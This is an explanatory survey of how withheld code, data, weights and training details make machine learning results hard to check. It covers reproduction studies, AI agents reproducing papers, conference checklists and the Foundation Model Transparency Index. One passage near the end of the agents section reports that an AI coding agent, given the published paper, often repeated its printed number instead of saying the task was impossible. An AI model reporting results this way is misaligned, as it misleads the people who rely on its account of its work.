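# Withholding code, data and training details in machine learning research

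## What is withheld, and how much harder does it make a result to check?

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Much of the field's knowledge comes from experiments in which researchers train a model, measure how well it does on a test, and publish the score. The paper that reports the score may leave out the code, the data, the trained model, or a full account of the training. Leech and colleagues (2024) call choices like these, which stop other people from checking a result or building on it, "irreproducible research practices."

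Without the code that prepares the data, trains the model and computes the score, an outsider has to rewrite the method from the paper's description. If the rewritten version gives a different score, it is hard to tell whether the mistake is in the original or the rewrite. An outsider who lacks the training and test data cannot run the same experiment and has to collect substitute data, which can be impossible in medicine. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) cites work on predicting which patients will die, where the original papers described their patients in too little detail for anyone to gather a comparable group.

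*Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. If the authors withhold them, an outsider must repeat the training, which may cost more than the outsider can afford and, because training involves chance, will not produce exactly the same model. *Training details* include the settings the authors chose (hyperparameters), the random seeds, the hardware, and how they split the data between training and testing. Someone who has the code but not these details has to guess them. *Training-data provenance* is the record of where the training data came from and how the developer obtained and processed it. Without that record, outsiders cannot find out whether a model learned from private messages, pirated books or the questions it was later tested on.

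How much it matters that something is withheld depends on what an outsider wants to do. Someone trying to *reproduce* a result checks whether the same conclusion comes out again. Someone trying to *audit* it checks whether the result means what the authors think it means, and whether they obtained it properly. Others only want to *build on* the work. A company adapting an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) for customer service may need only the weights, and may not care whether the published scores are correct. An auditor looking for copyrighted text needs to know where the training data came from, and would learn little from the weights. Reproducing a result is also not enough to audit it, because if the authors' code contains a bug, running it again on their data will return the same wrong number.

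Researchers use the word "reproducible" loosely. Raff and colleagues reserve it for a second team that reruns the original code on the original data, and speak of "replicability" when the second team writes its own code. The sense here is wider: a result is reproducible if independent investigators, following whatever documentation the authors shared, reach the same conclusions. That allows for degrees of documentation, and Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, use a scale with four of them:

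- R1, Description: only the research report is available.
- R2, Code: the report and the code.
- R3, Data: the report and the data.
- R4, Experiment: the report, the code and the data.

This scale does not rate weights or provenance separately. It suits research where the experimenter trains a fairly small model on a named dataset. A large language model with downloadable weights but secret code and data would be rated R1, the same as a model that nobody outside the company can run.

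### A score of 90%

Suppose a company announces that its new language model correctly answers 90% of the questions on a public test, but says nothing about its training data. The questions have been on the web for years. Developers gather training text from the web, so the questions and their answers may well be in the training data. This is called train-test overlap.

Say the model has memorized a share *m* of the questions and gets all of those right. On the remaining questions it has to rely on ability, and it gets a share *a* of them right. Then

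score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

The outsider knows that the score is 0.90 but not *m*, the share of questions the model memorized, or *a*, the share of the remaining questions it can answer. The score is equally consistent with an *a* of 90% if the model memorized nothing, 80% if it memorized half the questions, 50% if it memorized four-fifths, and 0% if it memorized nine-tenths.

An outsider who has the training data can search it for each test question and for close copies, remove the questions that turn up, and score the model on the rest. The search can miss a paraphrase or a translation, and it can flag questions the model did not memorize. Still, it lets outsiders measure *m* instead of guessing it. The developer can also run the search privately and publish the outcome, but then outsiders have to trust the developer's report.

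Suppose the company releases the weights but keeps the data secret. Anyone with enough hardware can confirm that the model scores 90%, but the weights don't include a record of the training documents, so outsiders can only test indirectly whether the model trained on the test questions. They can write new questions and see whether the score drops, or give the model the first half of an old question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. These tests are worth running, but they seldom settle the matter. A lower score on the new questions may only mean that they are harder, and a model that cannot recite a question may still have learned its answer.

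In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents (language models that can run commands and edit files by themselves) can reproduce machine learning papers. Although three of their four models are open-weight, they could not rule out that the models had trained on the papers' code. If the models had, a remembered fix would have counted as a success.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) went further with indirect tests in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. They gave agents the code and data of 54 papers, with identifying information removed, and asked for each paper's title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code, the better of their two agents, got all four right for 11.1% of the papers. It also did about as well on tasks from papers published after its training data ended (96.2% correct) as on those from earlier papers (93.3%). These results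 make wholesale recall unlikely, though the researchers accept that the models may have seen some of the papers. The second test also relies on a training detail, the date the training data ended, which outsiders usually learn from the developer.

### Two attempts to measure the cost

Gundersen and colleagues tried to measure how much sharing code and data helps by reproducing papers themselves. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, using citation counts from January 2018. They looked for code and data through links in the paper, web searches and the authors' pages. They skipped eight of the 30 papers because reproducing them would have required collecting new data or obtaining special hardware. They spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each of the other 22, and did not write to the original authors because they thought the documentation should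 be enough.

An "experiment" here is one method run on one dataset, so a paper may contain dozens. The team called a paper a success if every experiment they finished gave the same outcome as the paper or supported the same conclusion, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did. They recorded "no result" if they never got an experiment to finish.

| Materials available | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
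|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (R4) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (R3) | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If partial successes count, the team reproduced 6 of 7 papers with code and data (86%) and 5 of 15 with data only (33%).

The December 2024 preprint also contains a paper-by-paper table that disagrees with these totals. The table marks one paper as a success and nine as partial successes, while the abstract reports six successes and five partial successes. The labels seem to be wrong, because one paper marked as a failure has no failed experiments in its row. Gundersen and colleagues corrected the labels in the version published at the 2025 AAAI conference, and the table now matches the abstract.

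A bigger worry is that a paper could count as a success on very little evidence. For one paper, the team finished only one experiment out of ten, and counted the paper as a success because that result agreed with the original. They finished every experiment for only three of the 22 papers, and none of those three had shared code. Leaving out the partial successes widens the gap, to 5 of 7 against 1 of 15, but that count isn't sounder, because a paper most easily avoids the "partial" label when the team has finished only one or two of its experiments.

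Then there is the size of the sample. A standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion *p* from *n* trials is the 95% Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 6 of 7 this gives about 49% to 97%, and for 5 of 15 about 15% to 58%, so the two ranges overlap. By Fisher's exact test, the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven is about 0.06. The data therefore favor a real difference but leave its size very uncertain.

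Code sharing was also not randomly assigned. Authors who share code may be more careful in general, or may work with methods that are easier to run. The team had no success of any kind with ten of the data-only papers, and for seven of those it listed lack of time, under its 40-hour limit, as a reason. The results therefore partly reflect how long it takes to rewrite a program, and investigators who spent longer might have got further.

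Gundersen and colleagues conclude from the problems they recorded that the documentation of the data mattered more than the documentation of the code. In five papers, the dataset described did not match the version the team found online, and the team could not reproduce any of the five. It also failed to reproduce any of the four papers that did not explain how the data had been divided into training, validation and test sets. Poor documentation of the code seemed to do little harm. The team had at least some success with all three papers that left unclear which version of the code had produced the results, and with all four that did not give the random seeds.

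The finding about data is easy to believe, since using a different dataset changes the experiment. The finding about code is weaker than it looks, because only a paper that shares code can have most of these faults, and nearly all the papers that shared code succeeded anyway. In the team's statistical model, a missing random seed is even associated with success, presumably because it marks a paper whose code someone could read. The team also used 20 problem types to explain the results of only 22 papers, and had no separate papers to test the model on. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, with seven papers, messy code was better than none.

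An earlier and much larger effort had somewhat different results. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reported attempts to implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway for measurements of speed. Of the 255 papers, 162 (63.5%) met that standard.

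That is nearly twice the rate that Gundersen and colleagues got from data alone, and the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Raff worked without a 40-hour limit, and one reproduction took four and a half years, on and off. Raff also contacted authors for 50 papers and got replies for 26. Raff reproduced 22 of those 26 papers, and one of the 24 whose authors did not reply. Raff made all the attempts alone, and many of the papers came from areas Raff already knew well because the work began as part of building a software library.

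Raff found no significant link between whether authors released their code and whether Raff could reproduce the paper (*p* = 0.213). This does not contradict Gundersen and colleagues, because Raff never used the code. It suggests that authors who release code mostly don't write clearer papers than those who don't. Raff succeeded more often with papers that took few readings to follow and with papers that stated their hyperparameters, but never reproduced one that needed a computing cluster.

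### What AI agents change

Both studies cover papers from 2017 or earlier, and in both a person rewrote the code by hand. Since then, code sharing has become far more common, and AI agents can now do much of the rewriting. If rewriting takes little effort, missing code should matter less than it did.

Salunkhe and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, chose in advance one result to reproduce from each, and sorted the papers by what had been released. When code, data and weights were all available, the best AI agent reproduced the chosen result for 41% of papers. The best rate was 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when the code was missing. The drop from 41% to 27% could be chance. The strongest agent overall fell from 41% to 12% without code, which is too large a drop to be chance.

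So missing code still makes results harder to check, at least for these agents, but some of the difficulty comes from the agents themselves. In nearly half of the 132 attempts without code, the agent either ran the wrong experiment or wrote the method and never compared any part of it with the paper's numbers. Across the whole study, failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing time allowed. The study also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and stronger models might well do better on the same papers.

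Results from other groups suggest the same. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, barred their agents from using the papers' original code and ran them twelve times on four papers. The agents matched all 158 results they set out to match, but they chose both the targets and the rules for what counted as a match, which makes the finding less decisive. At least some of the four papers are also well known, and the models had probably seen other people's versions of the methods.

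Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They gave agents the original data from 48 social-science papers and a description of the methods with the results removed. The three best agents matched the direction of the original effect about 85% to 91% of the time. Most of the remaining errors came from papers that did not fully specify their methods, which was also Raff's complaint about machine learning papers. Human reproducers had already confirmed all 48 papers, so the agents were tested only on papers known to be reproducible.

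In other sciences, agents still struggle when they have to devise the workflow themselves. *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) set 93 tasks, mostly from physics, chemistry and biology, and supplied the paper, the data and the specialist software but no working procedure. The best of ten agent set-ups fully reproduced 13 of them (14%), although it earned 59% of the available marks on average. The agents lacked knowledge of physical and numerical choices that the researchers made but did not write down, such as when a simulation had run long enough.

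When researchers share their code, its condition affects how easily others can reproduce the results. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had four models try to reproduce 1,029 measurements from 36 papers at the 2026 ICML conference, first with the code as released and then with a version that another agent had repaired and documented. Average success rose from 76.4% to 92.6%, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9. This is better evidence on the documentation of code than anything in Gundersen and colleagues' seven papers, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The success rates overstate how reproducible the field's results are, because human reproducers had already confirmed all 1,029 measurements. Missing materials, broken dependencies or defects in the code blocked 12.7% of the 1,463 measurements in the full collection,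 even though the team had picked papers that had code.

A much larger and rougher exercise ran into the same obstacle. In a public challenge described in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organizers asked participants to run coding agents on every paper from that conference, on the grounds that many AI papers come without code. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the agents examined 2,226 papers, verified at least one claim in 51% of them and fully reproduced 266. Many of the rest stayed undecided because materials were missing or because participants could run only small-scale tests. The challenge also turned up a paper whose code optimized a different quantity from the one in its theory, an error that nobody could have found from the paper alone. An agent's ability to rewrite missing code is therefore not much use for an audit, because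 the rewritten program shows what the paper describes and the auditor needs to know what the authors ran.

None of these studies measured how much harder missing data makes a result to check. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers whose data they could not get, Kohler and colleagues skipped them, and under the rules of Hans and Bilionis a result that needs unavailable data can never count as matched. Gundersen and colleagues had done much the same years earlier. All of them treated missing data as the end of the attempt, which is reasonable, since programming skill cannot recover a private dataset. The claim that missing code is now a smaller obstacle than missing data therefore rests on how these studies are designed, not on a measured comparison. It is still probably right, because agents have made code easier to replace and have done nothing comparable for data, except where the data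 were generated by a published recipe.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested what agents do when materials are missing, though on a very small scale. With code and data, Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 tasks right. Ten of these tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to say so. Claude Code said so every time when it had only the files. When the researchers added the published paper, it said so in only 63.3% of cases and otherwise tended to repeat the number printed in the paper.

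## Have conference checklists made papers easier to reproduce?

Reproducing a paper depends on what its authors chose to release, and that choice is easiest to influence before publication, which in machine learning usually happens at a conference. Authors submit a paper, volunteer reviewers judge it, and if it is accepted, the authors send in a final version. Since 2019, most leading conferences have also required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist, a form stating what they report and share. Authors share far more than they did a decade ago, but there is little evidence that checklists are the reason, and much of the code they share is incomplete.

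### The 2019 program at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, was the first big conference to try this. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how its organizers combined a policy on code, a checklist and a public challenge. Under the policy, NeurIPS expected but did not require code for accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. Authors had until the deadline for the final version, which came after the reviewers had made their decisions. Authors also had to complete the checklist, answering yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether they defined their measurements and gave error bars. For the challenge, volunteers (many of them students on university courses) each picked an accepted paper and tried to reproduce it.

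Code sharing rose quickly:

| Conference | Policy on code | With code at submission | With code in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged, and counts in the decision | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The checklist probably contributed little to the increase. ICML, another leading conference, reached 67% in the same year with a code policy and no checklist. NeurIPS had also tried an early checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers, and fewer than half of those came with code.

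The checklist answers were not always reliable. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Some reviewers may have overlooked the files. For 36% of submissions, authors said that error bars did not apply to their results, which is hard to reconcile with the 87% who said they had clearly defined their statistics. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. Reviewers looked at the code in 2,255 of the 5,298 cases (43%) where it was available. Pineau and colleagues said they did not yet have conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of papers.

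The challenge could not establish whether checklists had made papers easier to reproduce. Participants signed up to reproduce 173 of roughly 1,400 accepted papers, and 84 of their reports went through review. Pineau and colleagues did not calculate a success rate, because they thought most of the reports were too detailed to reduce to a score.

Conferences on natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text, introduced their own checklist in 2020. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analyzed 10,405 responses to it and found that authors reported hyperparameters and summary statistics more often after it was introduced, but only 46% of submissions promised to release code.

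### What NeurIPS asks for now

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its original checklist with a broader one that also covers ethics and effects on society. NeurIPS (2021) drew on the earlier checklist and several other guidelines, sometimes copying their wording. NeurIPS now rejects any paper that omits the checklist, without sending it to reviewers. However, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in the *Main Track Handbook* that answering "no" to some questions is "typically not grounds for rejection."

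That leniency makes sense because authors who expected a "no" to get their paper rejected would be tempted to write "yes" anyway. But it also lets authors satisfy the checklist while sharing nothing. NeurIPS "strongly encourage[s]" authors to submit code when a main contribution rests on an experiment, but does not require it. If they do, the handbook asks them to include the training and evaluation programs and to list the other software needed. The code should ideally run as it stands, and authors must explain if it does not. For new datasets, the handbook recommends a long-term repository, a permanent identifier and a stated license, or a justification for doing without them.

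Reviewers do not have to open any of this material. The handbook also forbids them to give submitted code to any AI system that the conference has not approved. This rule protects authors' unpublished work, but it rules out probably the easiest way to check the code.

The other addition in 2026 is a reproducibility track. Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018 at ICLR, another large conference, and this year it became an official part of NeurIPS. The organizers explain in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) that the field rewards novelty, so researchers who check others' results need a publication route that makes the effort worthwhile. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a study first be accepted by a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and does not include it in the NeurIPS proceedings. Even in this track, sharing code is only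 "strongly recommended."

The track is small. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page lists 16 accepted papers, due to be presented on December 10, 2026. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers for its main track in 2025. Two of the 16 reproduce the same paper on interpretability, and two more reproduce the same paper on fairness. The reproducibility track gives people who check results some recognition, but it doesn't require anything new from the authors whose results they check.

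### Did checklists change what authors share?

The largest study of this question, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, June 2026), covers all 56,800 main-conference papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to separate experimental papers from theoretical ones and to record whether each paper contained seven things: pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), a link to code, an open dataset, the division of the data into training and test sets, the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings.

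To check the model, the team labeled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand. They scored it with F1, a measure that falls both when the model misses something and when it reports something that isn't there. It scored above 90% for pseudocode, code, datasets and hardware, 86% for experimental settings, and about 80% for data splits and software versions. That is accurate enough to trust the broad trends, which are large:

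| Share of experimental papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Open dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

Coakley and colleagues did not rerun any of these papers. To estimate how many are reproducible, they borrowed Gundersen and colleagues' success rates, 86% with code and data and 33% with data only. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% used open data without sharing code, so the estimate is

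0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

This figure matches the share of papers with both code and data only by coincidence. The same calculation for 2014 gives 0.11 × 86% + 0.57 × 33% ≈ 28%, so the estimated rate more than doubled.

The calculation counts every paper with private data as impossible to reproduce, although Coakley and colleagues say the reproducibility rate for those papers is unknown. Such papers made up 32% of the total in 2014 and 9% in 2024. Without them, the estimate rises from about 42% in 2014 to about 70% in 2024, a large improvement but not a doubling.

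The borrowed rates are the bigger problem because they are so uncertain. The 2024 estimate would be 35% with both rates at the bottom of their 95% intervals, and 78% with both at the top. The rates also date from a time when few authors shared code, and if those few were unusually careful, 86% is too high for today's papers. The rise in sharing is well established, but Coakley and colleagues call their 64% estimate of reproducibility highly uncertain.

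They then tested whether checklists had sped up the improvement. For each of the seven items at each of the five conferences, they fitted one trend line to the years before the checklist and another to the years after it. Of these 35 trends, 15 became steeper after the checklist. If checklists made no difference, about half would be expected to become steeper by chance, and the probability of at least 15 doing so would be 0.84, so the test shows no sign of a general benefit. At NeurIPS, the share of papers linking to code grew by 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.91 afterwards.

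The test could easily miss a real effect, though, because it detects only a change in slope. A checklist might instead raise sharing in a single step and leave it growing at the old rate. The jump at NeurIPS between 2018 and 2019 looks like such a step, even if the code policy is the more likely cause. Some items, such as open datasets, were also already common and so had little room to grow faster.

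There are also problems with the dates and categories. Coakley and colleagues date ICML's checklist to 2023, which leaves only two years for the "after" line, but Pineau and colleagues say ICML adapted the NeurIPS checklist in 2020. ICLR has never had a compulsory checklist, only an optional reproducibility statement. Authors also choose where to submit, so a change at one conference may reflect a change in who submits there rather than in authors' habits.

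At NeurIPS, which has had a checklist the longest, five of the seven trends became steeper, but those for code and datasets did not. Five or more of the seven would become steeper by chance about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence at most. Overall, the evidence suggests that checklists did not start the move toward sharing code, which was well under way before 2019. They may have improved the reporting of smaller details.

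Hardware reporting is the best candidate for an effect of checklists. Its trend became steeper at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS it went from 0.81 to 11.74 percentage points a year. Naming the hardware takes one sentence and reveals nothing useful to competitors, so a reminder could plausibly lead more authors to do it. Part of the increase may come from the checklist form, because NeurIPS authors include the completed form in the same PDF as the paper, and it has a question about computing resources. If the language model's input included those answers, it may have counted them.

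Coakley and colleagues also compared papers by academics with papers that had at least one author from industry, looking at each item, conference and year separately. Industry papers had the higher rate in 200 of 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie, so there was no clear difference overall. But academic papers led until 2017, and industry papers have led since 2018. Over the later part of that period, the share of papers with industry authors fell from its peak. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now publish mainly the work they are willing to document, which would improve the average without making the companies more open. The comparison excludes flagship models that companies keep secret, unless someone submits a paper about them.

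### What is behind the links

Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as sharing code if it mentioned a link, and did not check where the link led. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, did follow the links. They used a language model to find the most likely code link in each paper, tried to download the repository (the online folder that holds the code), and had the model look for programs that train or test the method. For the 4,037 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2024, they got these numbers:

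- 3,479 papers (86%) had a likely code link.
- 2,621 (65%) had a repository they could download.
- 2,056 (51%) had code for training or testing.
- 848 (21%) had model weights.

Some of the repositories held only a short description. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that other repositories have displayed "code coming soon" for a year or more.

By this count, about 49% of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 had training or testing code, compared with the 69% that linked to code at the five conferences Coakley and colleagues studied. If papers making up 20 percentage points of that 69% really had only data, Coakley and colleagues' estimate of reproducibility would fall from 64% to about 53%.

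Even that correction is probably too large, because the automated search seems to have gone wrong on NeurIPS papers. It found 684 without any web link in 2023, but only two in 2024. This is probably because the checklist printed with each paper contains links, which the model could mistake for links to the authors' code. In 2025 the team failed to download 2,067 of the supposed NeurIPS repositories, more than twice as many as the year before.

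Hicsonmez and colleagues also report a marked decline in code sharing in 2025 at every conference they studied, but their counts contradict this. The share of papers with training or testing code fell from 50.9% to 49.3% at NeurIPS and rose from 43.7% to 44.5% at ICML. Only ICCV, a computer vision conference, had a large drop, from 47.9% in 2023 to 41.0%. Sharing seems to have leveled off at the other conferences.

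A study that inspected a smaller sample more closely found more code, but also more problems with it. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, a system in which an AI agent compares a paper's claims with its code. They ran it on 100 experimental papers chosen at random from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. The study won the best paper award in this year's reproducibility track.

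AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers. After trying to refute its own findings in a second pass, it reported 609 discrepancies in those papers, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. AuditOwl also found bugs and serious errors of method. It could find the code that produced every result it tried to trace for only 8% of papers.

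Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the 609 findings, from 30 papers. They judged 1.7% to be wrong and 10% to be either wrong or trivial, so most of the 609 are probably real. The check did not measure how many problems AuditOwl missed. Other automated checkers miss many. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) reports a best result of 46.7% of 92 known discrepancies found. The true number may therefore be higher than 609. The 8% figure is less reliable, because the agent wrongly marks a result as having no code whenever it overlooks a script.

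AuditOwl's results are compatible with the rise that Coakley and colleagues found. Both studies found that most authors now release some code. They differ on how good that code is because a link count gives a paper full credit for a single link, while AuditOwl's strictest measure gives it no credit if the code for one traced result is missing, even when the code for nine others is available.

The 86% success rate behind Coakley and colleagues' estimate also rests on a much looser standard than AuditOwl's. A paper could count as a success if a single experiment matched, so incomplete code could be enough. An auditor trying to trace every number would fail with most of the papers in AuditOwl's sample. AuditOwl inspected code and ran small checks on it, so even for the 8%, the code exists but nobody has shown that it produces the published numbers.

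User complaints are further evidence of this. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects 7,553 reproducibility problems that people reported on the code pages of papers at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. The reports cover 1,149 of 12,686 papers, or about 9%, but the true share with problems must be higher, because people only report faults in code they try to use. A few popular repositories account for many of the complaints.

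Conferences could close some of this gap by checking what authors tell them. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their experiment logs and their model's raw predictions, so reviewers can recompute the published score without the full code. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, the check took about five minutes for a short evaluation script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. It would catch mistakes in calculating or copying a score, but a dishonest author could still forge the predictions.

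*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a more thorough approach that one conference has tried. Authors fill in a checklist with a row for every experimental figure and table in the main text, stating whether the data are available and how much of the result their code can reproduce. An AI agent then compares the code with the paper, runs it where feasible, and drafts requests for explanations or repairs. A human reviewer decides which requests to send. After the authors respond, the agent checks the revised code.

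## How open are the developers of large models, and how is openness scored?

Conference checklists apply only to work submitted to a conference. The companies behind the best-known AI systems can announce a model in their own report and choose what to include. Their products are mostly *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Most of these companies disclose little about how they built their models. Those that let anyone download the weights often reveal only slightly more about the training data.

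### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The most detailed measure of what these companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team of mostly university researchers has published three times since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and what the developer forbids.

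The team contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report on its flagship model. Seven sent one. For six more that it thought too important to leave out, the team wrote reports from public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything the researchers had missed. It did not score the other ten. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

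Two researchers then scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. They settled the rest by discussion. Each company could contest its scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

Four of the indicators bear directly on whether outsiders can check a model. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives the rules for each, along with the answers from IBM, the highest scorer:

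| Indicator | What earns the point | IBM's answer | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data replicability | Lists of all public training data and all training data available from third parties, and where to get them | Lists its datasets and links to the public ones; some of its own are private | Yes |
| External data access | Naming at least one financially independent organization with direct access to the data | An auditing firm has access, but the public does not | Yes |
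| Code access | Releasing code to train and run the model, which need not be the code used internally | Released training code and code to run the model | Yes |
| Train-test overlap | Reporting the overlap, and how it was measured, for every published test of ability | Did not measure it for this model | No |

These rules are less strict than their names suggest. IBM gets the point for replicability even though nobody outside the company could rebuild the whole dataset, because the rule exempts data that a developer made itself. The code point doesn't guarantee that an auditor can find a bug in the program IBM actually ran, but IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to earn it.

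Companies can also earn some points by explaining why they can't answer. IBM got the point for disclosing what it pays for licensed data partly by saying that one supplier's contract forbids disclosure. Since all indicators count equally, publishing an organization chart earns as many points as giving an outsider access to the training data. A company's total is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone could check a particular result. OpenAI scored 35 overall, but at most three of those points came from the 34 indicators on resources.

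### What the scores show

The 2025 scores range from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The average is 40.69, reported as 40 in the paper's abstract and 41 on the Index's website.

Training data is the weakest area. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages, subject matter, accessibility and replicability, and the companies earned an average of 15% of those points. Eight of the 13 earned none. Twelve companies published test results on their models' abilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun the tests.

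No company earned the point for train-test overlap, which outsiders need to know to interpret a score like the 90% in the earlier example. IBM said it would publish overlap figures for its next generation of models.

The zero partly reflects a strict rule that gives no credit to a company that reports overlap for only some of its tests. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, a 2025 position paper by Zhang and colleagues, found that 9 of 30 models reported overlap. Developers of four of the nine did so by releasing the training data under open licenses. The Index leaves out non-profit and academic developers, so it misses some of the groups most likely to do this.

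### Has transparency declined?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has been reversed. Some companies do disclose less than before, but the averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall.

The 2024 score was high partly because of a new method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but asked companies to report on themselves instead of relying on what the team could find. The companies responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public benefited, but much of this gain depended on companies' willingness to report. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to report fell from 74% to 30% in 2025.

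The team also scored a different set of companies in 2025. Nine companies appear in both editions, and based on the published scores, their average fell by only about five or six points, to 49. The four new companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop therefore comes from the change in companies.

Even the scores of the same nine companies aren't fully comparable, because the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team derived the other 36 from old ones. The team deliberately made some indicators harder to meet. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, such as "text generation," but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

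A company's score also depends on who writes its report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in openness, because the companies that wrote their own reports also did better, by 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the weights can be downloaded. But a company writing its own report can also disclose facts that no search would have found. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may partly explain why their scores fell. Mistral, which fell 37 points, had also replaced an open-weight flagship model with a closed one.

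These changes in method cannot explain why companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024, AI21 Labs said that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither gave the equivalent information for its 2025 model. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Meta and OpenAI wrote their own transparency reports in both years, so a change of author does not explain why their scores fell by 29 and 14 points.

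There is therefore good evidence of a decline at particular companies, but only weak evidence of one across the industry. IBM gained 31 points over the same year, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. A total for the nine unchanged indicators would have been a fairer test than the overall average, but Wan and colleagues give examples instead.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. It covers models including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all of which their developers have since replaced. It records what companies disclosed in 2025, before the legal duties discussed in the next section had much effect.

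### Open weights without open data

Five of the 13 companies in the Index let anyone download their flagship model's weights. They averaged 50 points, against 35 for the eight that did not. But most of that lead is due to IBM, and without it the open-weight average drops to 39.

Among the five open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much better known, average 30. Writer keeps its weights closed and scored 72, more than twice the score of any of those three. An outsider can therefore infer very little about what else a developer has disclosed from the fact that its model's weights are available.

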